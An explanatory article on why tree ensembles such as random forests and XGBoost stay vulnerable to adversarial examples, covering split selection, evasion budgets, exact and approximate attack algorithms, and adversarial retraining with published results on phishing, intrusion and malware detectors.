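# Why adversarially trained random forests and other tree ensembles often stay fragile

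## Tree ensembles, adversarial examples and adversarial training

A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds are random forests and boosted trees. People use them mostly on tables, where each row is a case, such as a bank transaction or network connection, and each column is a measured feature. Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026), in *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, still count tree-based models among the most competitive methods for predicting values from tables, although some reports find that newer neural networks such as TabPFN now match or beat them.

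Tree ensembles are also susceptible to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024, *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*). A common defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from such inputs together with their correct labels. This usually makes neural networks harder to fool, but it often helps tree ensembles only a little or not at all. One explanation is that the trees overfit to the changed inputs in their training data.

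### Growing one tree

A decision tree is a series of threshold tests, each on a single feature. In a filter for web addresses, the first test might be whether the address is longer than 41.5 characters. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds either a class label or the mix of classes among the training examples that ended there. Because each test uses only one feature, the leaves divide the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and the output is constant within each box.

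The training algorithm chooses the tests one at a time, from the top down. At each node it tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups purest. A usual score is the Gini impurity. If a group contains class $k$ in proportion $p_k$, its impurity is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 ,$$

which is the chance of mislabelling a random member of the group by drawing its label at random from the group's own mix. A group with one class has impurity 0, and an even mix of two classes has impurity 0.5.

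Suppose the training data contain ten addresses. Five are legitimate, with lengths of 20, 28, 35, 52 and 75 characters, and five are phishing addresses, with lengths of 48, 64, 70, 88 and 95. The impurity before any split is 0.5. A threshold at 58 puts four legitimate addresses and one phishing address on the short side, and one legitimate and four phishing addresses on the long side. Each side has impurity 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so their weighted average is also 0.32. A threshold at 41.5 puts only three legitimate addresses on the short side, which therefore has impurity 0. The long side has two legitimate and five phishing addresses, with impurity 1 − (2/7)² − (5/7)² ≈ 0.41. The average weighted by group size is 0.7 × 0.41 ≈ 0.29. No other threshold on length gives a lower value, so the algorithm splits at 41.5.

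It then repeats the search inside each impure group. With no depth limit, it continues until every leaf is pure, which on these data adds thresholds at 50, 58, 72.5 and 81.5. The finished tree has six leaves, labelled alternately "legitimate" and "phishing", and classifies all ten training addresses correctly.

### Forests and boosting

A single tree depends heavily on the accidents of its training data. Ensembles dilute that dependence, in two rather different ways.

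*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) set out the standard form of the algorithm. For each tree, the algorithm draws a new training set by randomly sampling the original rows with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them. At each node, it looks for the best split among a small random subset of the features. It grows every tree to full size without pruning, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes from the trees. A common variant averages the trees' class proportions instead of counting votes.

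Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the current ensemble. With the two classes written as $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, the ensemble computes a score $F(x) = \sum_t f_t(x)$, the sum of its trees' outputs, and the sign of the score gives the class. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses a version that weights each training point by $\exp(-yF(x))$ when fitting the next tree. A correctly classified point with $yF(x) = 1$ gets a weight of 0.37, while a misclassified point with $yF(x) = -1$ gets 2.72, more than seven times as much. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, fits each new tree by minimising the loss of the updated ensemble plus a penalty on the number of leaves and the size of their values; *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) sets out this objective in work on intrusion detection.

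Boosting defines a loss for the whole ensemble and lowers it in each round. A random forest grows its trees independently, and *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) stresses that this procedure does not directly optimise any loss across the ensemble. This difference matters in adversarial training, where the training objective includes an attacker.

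### Overfitting in the ordinary sense

Overfitting is a gap between training error and held-out error, where the model does well on the examples it learned from but worse on new ones from the same source. The six-leaf tree above, for instance, labels every address between 50 and 58 characters legitimate because of one 52-character example. If that example was a fluke, the tree will misclassify new addresses of about that length.

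Averaging many trees reduces memorisation because each tree is grown from different rows and features. The errors trees make by fitting flukes in the training data therefore differ and partly cancel, while the pattern the trees share remains. The remaining memorisation stays close to individual training points, a property that *Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) examines under the name "spiked-smooth".

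A forest can be much more accurate than its individual trees. On a letter-recognition dataset, Breiman estimated that individual trees misclassified 19.8% of held-out examples on average, while the forest of 100 such trees misclassified 3.5% of the test set. On a small set of sonar readings, the figures were 31.7% and 15.9%. He also proved that a forest's error on new data converges to a limit as the number of trees grows, and concluded that forests "do not overfit as more trees are added".

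That conclusion is narrower than the reputation it helped create. It covers the number of trees, but not their depth or how high the limit is. A random forest usually still fits its training data perfectly, so by the definition above there is nearly always some gap, though it tends to be tolerable on ordinary data. Curth and colleagues also argue that forests work only partly by cancelling noise, because an average of trees can represent functions that the individual trees cannot.

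### Evasion and the attacker's budget

Evasion is an attack on a finished model. The attacker leaves the training data and the model alone and changes an input at the time of use, so that the model misclassifies it. (Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning.)

Without some limit on the change the problem would be trivial, since anyone can turn a phishing address into a legitimate one by replacing it altogether. Researchers therefore give the attacker a budget, usually written $\epsilon$, and a norm in which to measure the change. Take a change that adds 3 to the first feature, leaves the second alone and subtracts 4 from the third. Its L0 size is 2, the number of features changed. Its L1 size is 7, the total change. Its L2 size is 5, the Euclidean length, and its L-infinity size is 4, the largest change to any one feature. (L0 is not strictly a norm, but the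 literature treats it as one.)

The choice of norm reflects an assumption about the attacker. An L0 budget of 2 permits large changes to any two features, whereas an L-infinity budget permits a small change to every feature at once. Most norms also need the features on a common scale. Andriushchenko and Hein rescale all features to lie between 0 and 1. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) measures changes in standard deviations and uses L-infinity budgets of up to 0.3. A budget of 0.3 therefore represents different amounts of change in different papers, and robustness figures are comparable only at the same budget, norm and scaling.

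Robust test error is the share of held-out inputs that the model already misclassifies or that an attacker can push into misclassification within the budget. In symbols, let $\delta_i^*$ be the smallest change that makes the model get input $i$ wrong, with $\delta_i^* = 0$ if it is wrong already. For $n$ held-out inputs and a norm $p$,

$$\text{robust test error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\|\delta_i^*\|_p \le \epsilon\,\big],$$

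where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard for a large ensemble, so many studies run an attack that may miss some adversarial examples. The error they report is then a lower bound on the true one, and a weak attack flatters the model.

The ten addresses show how much ordinary and robust error can differ, even when both are measured on the training points for simplicity. The six-leaf tree classifies every address correctly. But if an attacker can change an address's length by up to three characters, the addresses of 48, 52, 70 and 75 characters can all cross a threshold, so the robust error is four in ten. For example, padding the 48-character phishing address to 51 characters gets it labelled legitimate. A tree with only the first split, at 41.5, misclassifies the 52- and 75-character addresses even without an attack.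 None of the others is within three characters of the threshold, so the tree's robust error is also two in ten.

In practice the question matters most where someone gains by a wrong answer and can alter the input, and many of the classifiers in such places are tree ensembles:

- **Phishing.** Rajhans and Khawarev trained an XGBoost model that classified 98.1% of unaltered web addresses correctly. Under one attack, its accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 fell to about 36%.
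- **Intrusion detection.** In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023), four tree-based models each scored over 99% at telling attacks from normal traffic between connected devices. XGBoost dropped to 68.35% on the adversarial versions, the lowest score of the four.
- **Malware.** *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) reports that detectors with good ordinary performance are generally vulnerable to evasion. Features matter as well as the type of model, and a random forest on hand-picked features withstood 98.5% of the attacks.
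- **Fraud.** The baseline in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) is a boosted ensemble from the LightGBM library. At a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught 58% of positive cases before any attack, so an attacker starts from a detector with little to spare.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest total loss on the training points as they are. Adversarial training looks for the model with the smallest total loss after an attacker has done their worst to each point:

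$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x_i + \delta;\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for everything that defines the model (for a tree, its features, thresholds and leaf values), $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a training input and its correct label, and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximization holds the model fixed and searches for the most damaging change within the budget. The outer minimization adjusts the model to classify the changed inputs correctly. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) describes how training alternates between the two in practice, attacking the current model, adjusting it, and attacking again.

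The two objectives select different trees on the ten addresses. If each error adds 1 to the loss, the six-leaf tree has a total loss of 0 on the unaltered points and the one-split tree has a total loss of 2, so ordinary training selects the six-leaf tree. With the worst change of up to three characters at each point, the six-leaf tree's loss rises to 4 and the one-split tree's stays at 2, so adversarial training selects the one-split tree.

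Using shallow trees does not seem to be enough to make an ensemble robust. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested shallow boosted trees, on the reasoning that less depth gives stronger protection against overfitting. However shallow the trees were, ordinarily trained ensembles remained much less robust than ensembles whose training took the attacker into account.

For neural networks, the gradient of the loss guides both the search for adversarial examples and the training against them. Trees have no useful gradient because their output is constant inside each box of the input space. The simplest substitute is adversarial retraining, which involves attacking a trained model, adding the adversarial examples to the data with their correct labels, and training again.

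### The puzzle

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, tested this retraining on random forests with nine datasets. They attacked each training point once, retrained on the enlarged data, and measured how far an attack had to move a test input to change its predicted class. After retraining, that distance was between 0.87 and 1.19 times its previous value. It shrank on three datasets, where the retrained forest was, if anything, slightly easier to fool.

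Adversarial training clearly helps in some cases. Floris and colleagues retrained a forest that screens web requests for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a form field. On one of their two datasets, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the retrained forest detected 84.9% of adversarial requests, up from 64.3% before retraining. They had optimised the test attacks separately against the retrained model. An explanation of why retraining fails must therefore also allow for cases where it works.

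According to the overfitting account, a retrained ensemble learns the particular adversarial examples in its training data and little about the inputs around them. This is puzzling because averaging is well known to protect forests against that kind of memorising on ordinary data. In principle, both can be true, because ordinary test error depends on where new inputs happen to fall. Few of them fall on a small spike around one training point, but an attacker with a budget can search for it.

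## How a small change flips a tree ensemble

An ensemble's output is constant inside each box of the input space and jumps only at the edges. An input just short of a threshold therefore gets exactly the same score as one in the middle of the box, so the score doesn't show how near the edge is. All the trees together determine the boxes, because two inputs are sure to get the same score only if they reach the same leaf in every tree. Yang and colleagues give an upper limit of $L^T$ boxes for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, this is about $10^{90}$, although many of those combinations may contain no input because their leaves have contradictory conditions.

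### Thresholds close to the data

An input's distance from the nearest damaging edge depends on where training puts the thresholds, but the usual split scores ignore that distance. Suppose the training data contain one legitimate address at (0.49, 0.20) and one phishing address at (0.51, 0.80), with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.50 on either feature separates the two points and lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0. The points are 0.02 apart on the first feature and 0.60 apart on the second, but the two splits tie because Gini impurity depends only on the class counts on each side.

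If the tree splits on the first feature, an attacker can move either point across the threshold with a change of just over 0.01. If it splits on the second, the attacker needs just over 0.30, thirty times as much. An arbitrary detail of the software, such as the order of the columns, determines which tree training produces.

With more data, the fragile split can be more accurate than the robust one on unperturbed points. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* gives an example with ten points, where a horizontal split classifies 80% correctly and a vertical split somewhat fewer. Ordinary training picks the horizontal split, but all ten points lie close to that line, so an attacker with a small L-infinity budget can reduce its accuracy to 0. A robust split search would pick the vertical split, which keeps 70% accuracy under any attack within the same budget.

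Picking a different tree with about the same accuracy may not help either. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies whole sets of small decision trees that are all nearly as accurate as the best one, using three datasets with yes-or-no features (COMPAS, default-credit and FICO). An attack that targeted each tree separately and could flip one feature in each row cut accuracy by at least 60% for every tree but one.

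Averaging smooths this out only if the trees are weak in different places. In the two-point example, boosting software that always breaks ties the same way would split tree after tree at the narrow gap, and all the jumps would add up at one threshold. A forest that offers each tree one feature at random would split about half its trees on each feature, and its robustness would depend on which feature happened to get more trees. With many features, an attacker can also combine jumps from different places. If 60 of 100 trees vote for the correct class, the attacker needs to flip only 11 of those 60, and an L-infinity budget allows every feature to be moved at once.

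The weak places in trained ensembles seem to cluster. Cascioli and colleagues generated 10,000 adversarial examples each against an ensemble for handwritten digits and one for web spam. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. They hypothesize that some parts of an ensemble are disproportionately sensitive, so crossing a few particular thresholds changes the output a lot.

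### Why the nearest adversarial example is hard to find

Measuring robustness exactly means finding, for each input, the smallest change that alters the predicted class. This is easy for a single tree, because we can compute the distance to every leaf with a different label and take the shortest. Checking individual leaves doesn't work for an ensemble, because each of its regions is a combination of leaves from different trees.

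Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that the difficulty is fundamental. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes every clause in a list true. A clause might be "A or not B or C". No known method always solves 3-SAT quickly.

The proof turns any such list into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. Exactly one path through that tree makes the clause false; for the clause above, it is the path with A false, B true and C false. If the list has 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −13 and all the other leaves have the value +1. An input that satisfies every clause then scores +13, while an input that fails any clause scores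 at most −13 + 12 = −1. A method that could quickly determine, for every tree ensemble, whether an input with a positive score exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

This makes it NP-complete to decide whether an ensemble ever outputs the other class, even when no norm or budget limits the change to the input.

But the proof concerns the worst case, and it builds ensembles that a training algorithm would be unlikely to produce. Kantchelian and colleagues left open whether ordinary forests and boosted trees might be easy to attack in practice. Some special cases also have fast exact solutions. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) lists single trees and boosted ensembles in which every tree has only one test.

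### The exact search

For the general case, Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. General-purpose software can solve such programs. The output does not change inside a box, so the attacker only needs to consider the point in each box nearest to the original input. At that point, each feature either keeps its original value or moves to the edge of an interval between two thresholds, so the number of options is finite, though possibly enormous.

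A single tree with two features can show how the program works. The tree first tests whether $x_1 < 2$. If so, it tests whether $x_1 < 1$, and outputs −2 for yes and 1 for no. Otherwise it tests whether $x_2 < 1$, and outputs −1 for yes and 2 for no. The original input, (0, 3), scores −2, and the attacker wants a score of at least 0.

The program has a variable for each test, equal to 1 if the test comes out true: $p_0$ for $x_1<2$, $p_1$ for $x_1<1$ and $p_2$ for $x_2<1$. It has another variable for each leaf, $l_1$ to $l_4$, equal to 1 if the input ends there. The constraints are

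$$
\begin{aligned}
& p_1 \le p_0, \qquad l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4 = 1, \qquad l_1 + l_2 = p_0,\\
& l_1 \le p_1 \le 1 - l_2, \qquad l_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_4,\\
& -2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint keeps the tests consistent, since a number below 1 is also below 2. The next four make the input end in exactly one leaf and tie that leaf to the answers on the path to it. The last one is the attacker's goal, the sum of the active leaf values. For an ensemble, this sum runs over all the trees. It is the only constraint that directly links the leaves of different trees, which otherwise interact only through the thresholds on features they share.

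What remains is the distance, which the program writes as a weighted sum of the test variables. For the squared L2 distance from (0, 3) it is

$$4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2 .$$

Two leaves have a positive value. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 reaches the leaf with value 1, at a squared distance of 1, and raising it to 2 reaches the leaf with value 2, at a squared distance of 4. The solver picks the first. Under L0 the two would tie, because each changes one feature. L-infinity needs one extra variable, an upper bound on the change to every feature, which the solver minimizes.

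The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. If the solver finishes, it returns the smallest distance at which any attack can succeed, up to a small numerical tolerance. The program can also include further constraints, such as requiring exactly one of a group of yes-or-no features to be "yes", which helps rule out inputs that could not occur.

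### Faster searches

The same 2016 paper gives a quick method for the L0 norm. It changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, and stops when the predicted class flips. Finding the best change is the slow step, because a naive search would rerun the whole ensemble for every threshold in it.

Symbolic prediction avoids most of that work. The algorithm runs an input through each tree while allowing any one feature to change, without choosing that feature in advance. At each test, it follows every branch the input could reach with at most one changed feature. At each leaf, it records the changed feature, the range of values that leads there and the leaf's output. It then combines these records across trees to find the best one-feature change, visiting each node at most once. The result is not always the smallest possible change,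 but the method was fast enough for Kantchelian and colleagues to generate over 11 million adversarial examples while training a hardened model by what they call adversarial boosting.

Yang and colleagues used a more geometric method, which also works for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Their exact attack finds the point closest to the input in each region with a different label, then keeps the closest of these points. A large forest has far too many regions to search this way, so the approximate version checks only regions that contain training points of another class, starting from the training points nearest to the input. This takes little computation, but it can miss a small region that would change the label but contains no training point.

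Zhang and colleagues describe each input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Their search starts from an adversarial example, perhaps a distant one, and checks all its neighbours, the valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree. It moves to the neighbour closest to the original input among those the ensemble still misclassifies, and repeats this until no such neighbour is closer than the current tuple. Changing one leaf can move the input a long way across a flat region, which helps the search get past places where other attacks stall. In an example with three trees and two features, an attack that follows the decision boundary in small steps gets stuck because the path to a better region first leads away from the original input. The leaf-tuple search moves directly to that region.

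They compared the three approaches on ordinarily trained boosted trees. The table gives the average L-infinity change each attack needed, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and the average time per input. For the slowest exact runs, the average covers 50 inputs.

| Dataset | Exact program | Leaf-tuple search | Approximate region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 (0.013 s) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.247 (0.0008 s) |
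| Forest cover type | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.032 (0.038 s) | 0.086 (3.05 s) |
| Ten handwritten digits | 0.014 (375 s) | 0.029 (0.237 s) | 0.983 (4.11 s) |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.004 (0.036 s) | 0.099 (55.3 s) |

The exact column shows that a change of 0.014 is enough to flip a prediction on the digits. That is less than four of the 255 steps between black and white. On the breast cancer data the attacker needs a change about sixteen times as large, so fragility varies greatly by dataset.

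The last column shows how relying on an approximate search alone can make a fragile model look extremely robust. On the digits, the smallest change the approximate region search found was nearly the full range of a pixel, about seventy times the true minimum. The leaf-tuple search was off by a factor of about two there and was much closer on the other three datasets. On random forests, under L2, it came within 7% of the exact distance on all nine datasets in the comparison.

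A later improvement uses the fact that attacks on a model tend to change the same few features. Robustness tests usually attack the same model thousands of times, and earlier methods started afresh for each input. Cascioli and colleagues first attack a few hundred inputs, count which features change most often, and then let the remaining attacks change only those. Holding the other features fixed shrinks the trees. If a person's age stays at 55, a test for "age under 50" has only one possible answer, so the algorithm can delete the test and the branch that can no longer be reached.

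Across forests, XGBoost models and specially hardened forests, this restricted search ran about nine times faster than the full one on average. It used 17% of the features and found an adversarial example for about 90% of the inputs that have one. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the restricted one fails, so it finds an adversarial example whenever the full search would, and it was still about four times faster. But the example it returns may not be the nearest one. This doesn't affect robust error at a fixed budget, which depends only on whether an adversarial example exists, but it inflates estimates of the average distance.

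### Digits 2 and 6

With an exact attack in hand, Kantchelian and colleagues could compare ordinary tree ensembles with other kinds of model. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing. They trained seven models without any hardening:

| Model | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
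| Random forest (80 trees, depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network (three hidden layers) | 0.25% | best effort |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 0.25% | best effort |

A convex polytope machine takes the maximum over several linear classifiers for each class and is equivalent to a particular type of shallow neural network. A support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel scores an input by its similarity to selected training points, which decreases smoothly with distance.

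The test used 100 images that all the models classified correctly, and measured how much each image had to change before a model got it wrong. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four norms (L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity), and under L1 and L2 negligible changes were enough. The RBF support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to fool, and the neural network and the polytope machine were very similar in how hard they were to fool.

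The comparison is slightly uneven because only some of the attacks were exact. The attacks on the network and the support vector machine used gradient descent, or a feature-by-feature search for L0, and can stop at a larger change than necessary. The measured robustness of these two models is therefore an upper limit, and the gap between them and the trees may be smaller than it looked. The support vector machine's first place is the least certain part of the ranking.

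But the trees were also easier to fool than the two logistic regressions and the polytope machine, which also faced exact attacks. The polytope machine is the most important comparison because it was as accurate as the forest and is close to a neural network. The trees made far fewer errors on unaltered images than the linear models did, so low accuracy does not explain their result.

The result also bears on why adversarial examples exist. One hypothesis at the time was that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. Boosted trees are highly nonlinear, yet they were more fragile than the network on this task.

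Still, the experiment used only one easy task with two classes, and one trained model of each kind. The authors also chose the models' settings based on error on the test images, which probably makes the reported error rates slightly too low. The experiment shows that accurate tree ensembles can be much more fragile than other accurate models, but not that they always are.

### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

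More recent measurements use tables instead of images and add tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, to the comparison. These are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. For a new task, they take a set of labelled rows and the row to classify as input, and need no further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked such models alongside ordinary trees and other networks, using data on loan applications, web addresses and survival in intensive care. The distance budget was 0.5, and the altered rows had to follow each dataset's rules, such as known relations between features. The table shows the percentage of positive cases that each model classified correctly before and after the attack.

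| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |

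Both tree ensembles lost more than half of their correct answers on the loan data, and XGBoost lost more than four fifths of them on the web addresses. The 2016 ranking did not hold here, because on every dataset the trees fell between the strongest and the weakest neural network. The foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost. This time the networks faced the stronger attack, which combined a gradient attack with a subsequent evolutionary search. The gradient part does not work on trees, so they faced only the search. An exact attack might have lowered the tree figures further.

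Rajhans and Khawarev found comparable losses in security data. Besides the phishing addresses, they attacked three network-traffic datasets, again with budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations. Undefended forests and XGBoost models were at least 96% accurate on unaltered inputs across all four datasets. A random search that kept any changes that raised the model's error reduced XGBoost's accuracy, averaged over the budgets, to between 30% and 46%. Forest accuracy ranged from 18% to 79%, so neither type was consistently safer. The search made only 150 queries per input, and a longer one could well have caused more errors.

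A high evasion rate can mean that the attack chooses its changes well or that almost any change would fool the model. To distinguish between these, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also tested random noise of the same maximum size. For the attack, they trained a small neural network to imitate each model, used gradients to attack the imitation, and tried the altered rows on the original. The limit on the change to each feature ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations (L-infinity norm).

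On traffic from household devices, some infected with malware, XGBoost's evasion rate exceeded the noise rate by 52 percentage points at a budget of just 0.10. At 0.50, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, while noise changed 26.1%. On CIC-IDS2017, which contains general network attacks, XGBoost's largest gap was 38.5 points, at a budget of 0.30. TabPFN-2.5 was about as vulnerable, with largest gaps of 54.3 points on the household traffic and 38.0 on CIC-IDS2017. TabICL's gap on CIC-IDS2017 shrank from 35.1 points at the smallest budget to 0.6 at the largest, where noise changed nearly as many correct predictions as the attack.

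The noise figure for XGBoost is consistent with thresholds that run close to the data. If random noise of at most half a standard deviation per feature overturns a quarter of the model's correct answers, many inputs must be close, in several directions, to a point where the prediction becomes wrong.

All of these results assume that the attacker can change most or all of the features, and one study found almost the opposite when this assumption did not hold. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 with 82 features and let the attacker alter only 42, broadly those that depend on what the attacker's own computer sends and when. Features describing the victim's responses and the connection's technical flags stayed fixed.

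Zaro then ran the exact mixed-integer search on samples of attack traffic. At an L-infinity budget of 0.2, which roughly doubles a typical feature, the solver proved that at least 99.8% of the attacks could not evade the forest, and the figure for XGBoost rounded to 100%. At 0.5, which multiplies a typical feature by about five, the figures were still at least 98.8% for the forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. Under a best-effort search at the larger budget, a convolutional neural network on the same data detected only 18.7% of attacks. As in 2016, the trees faced the exact attack and the network the weaker one, but this time the trees detected far more attacks.

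Zaro suggests, but has not tested, that many of the decisive thresholds are on features the attacker cannot change. An input can sit very close to the edge of a box and still be safe if crossing any damaging edge would require changing one of those features. Nassiri and colleagues fooled XGBoost on data from the same source when they allowed changes to every feature, which fits that explanation. But they also trained on only 2,000 rows, scaled the features differently and counted errors in both directions, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of restricting which features the attacker can change.

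## How adversarial training is done without gradients

Any attack that finds adversarial examples for a tree ensemble can also supply training data for the next one. Adversarial retraining works this way, with no gradient and no change to the software that grows the trees:

1. Train an ensemble on the original data.
2. Attack it. For each training point, search within the budget for a changed input that the ensemble gets wrong.
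3. Give each changed input the label of the point it came from.
4. Append these labelled inputs to the training data.
5. Train a new ensemble on the enlarged data.
6. Attack the new ensemble, and repeat until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds is over.

Step 3 is sound only if the change is too small to alter the true class. Trees differ most from neural networks in step 5. A network can start from its current weights and take a few gradient steps on the new examples. In a tree, the first threshold determines which points reach every later one, so retraining normally means growing all the trees again.

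Many studies run only part of the loop. *Can Machine Learning Model with Static Features be Fooled* (2019) mixes a random 60% of the original data with a random 60% of the adversarial examples and trains a new forest on the mixture once. Yang and colleagues also retrained once, as did Rajhans and Khawarev, who added examples equal to 25% of the training set. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the loop with boosted trees, training a new model in each round on new adversarial examples and on the validation examples that the current model gets wrong. It also keeps the models from earlier rounds, weighted by their accuracy.

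### A near miss and a full-budget example

Two training points can show why the choice of added example matters. The class A point is at (0.45, 0.2), the class B point is at (0.55, 0.8), and the attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.1. A threshold of 0.50 on either feature separates the points. If the software breaks the tie by choosing feature 1, each point is only 0.05 from the threshold, so the attacker can push either one across.

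Suppose the attack on A returns (0.51, 0.2), just past the threshold, and we add it to the data as class A. On feature 1, the A points are now at 0.45 and 0.51 and the B point is at 0.55. A threshold of 0.53 separates the classes perfectly, so the features tie again and the software picks feature 1 again. The new tree classifies all three points correctly, but the attacker can still fool it by moving A to 0.54, which is within the budget. Retraining has also moved the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02 away from B, so a smaller change to B now fools the tree.

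Adding the full-budget point (0.55, 0.2) as class A gives a different result, because that point has the same value on feature 1 as B and no threshold on feature 1 can then separate the classes. The best threshold on that feature leaves an average Gini impurity of 0.33, while a threshold of 0.50 on feature 2 leaves 0. The software therefore splits on feature 2, where both original points are 0.30 from the threshold, three times the attacker's budget.

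More rounds of near misses may not help. If each round adds an A point just past the current threshold, the next threshold falls midway between that point and B. B's distance from the threshold shrinks by at least half each round, and the split stays on feature 1 until an added point reaches 0.55.

Attacking both classes would help here. If the training data also includes B's adversarial example at (0.49, 0.8), the order along feature 1 is A, B, A, B, so a single split can separate the classes only on feature 2. However, security studies often attack only the malicious class, because only attackers gain from having their samples misclassified.

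### What the other settings change

The training budget determines which splits the added examples can rule out. In the two-point problem, a training budget of 0.05 allows A to be moved as far as 0.50 on feature 1. Adding that example shifts the threshold to 0.525, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can still cross it. With a training budget of 0.30, the changed versions of A and B can have the same value on feature 2 as well, so no single threshold classifies every example correctly.

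Training on full-budget examples can also do harm on real data. One of Rajhans and Khawarev's forests became slightly easier to fool after retraining, and they concluded that the full-budget examples had been too aggressive for it. A tree ensemble can also misclassify a narrow strip between the original point and the full-budget example, and training on that example may not correct the error.

The share of added examples determines how much weight they carry in training. When there are few, misclassifying them adds little to the training error, but when there are many, they dominate the choice of splits. If they all come from one class, adding many also shifts the class balance. For example, when three quarters of the original rows are negative, adding one negative example per negative row raises the negative share to 86%.

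The number of rounds matters because each set of examples targets the weaknesses of one model. The next model has different thresholds, and the old examples may be far from them.

### Why forests are awkward

The trees in a random forest grow independently, so there is no ensemble to attack until all of them are finished. Finished trees can't be changed, so the adversarial examples can only influence a new forest.

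Each tree still trains on only part of the added data, because its random sample of a large dataset includes a given row only about 63% of the time. For any given training point, about 40% of the trees therefore train on both the point and the adversarial example made from it, 23% on only the original, 23% on only the example and 14% on neither. In the two-point problem, a tree that doesn't train on the full-budget example can split on feature 1 again.

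The random choice of features adds to this. By default, scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* considers only the square root of the number of features at each split, or 28 of the 784 pixels in a digit image. If none of the robust features are among those 28, the tree has to split on something else, regardless of the added examples.

Some of the added adversarial examples also do little to improve individual trees. When a forest of 100 trees misclassifies an example by 51 votes to 49, almost half the trees already classify it correctly. Boosting would fit the next tree to the ensemble's remaining error, but a random forest trains each tree without using the errors of the others.

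Yang and colleagues gave single trees and forests the same single round of adversarial training. For single trees, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example after training was 0.85 to 2.36 times its earlier value, with a median of 1.11 over the nine datasets. For forests, the median was only 1.03. The attack on single trees was exact while the one on forests was approximate, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

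### Adversarial boosting

Boosting avoids the main difficulty with forests because it produces a partial ensemble after every round. In adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues attack that partial ensemble before growing each new tree. They used this method to harden their boosted-tree model for distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s.

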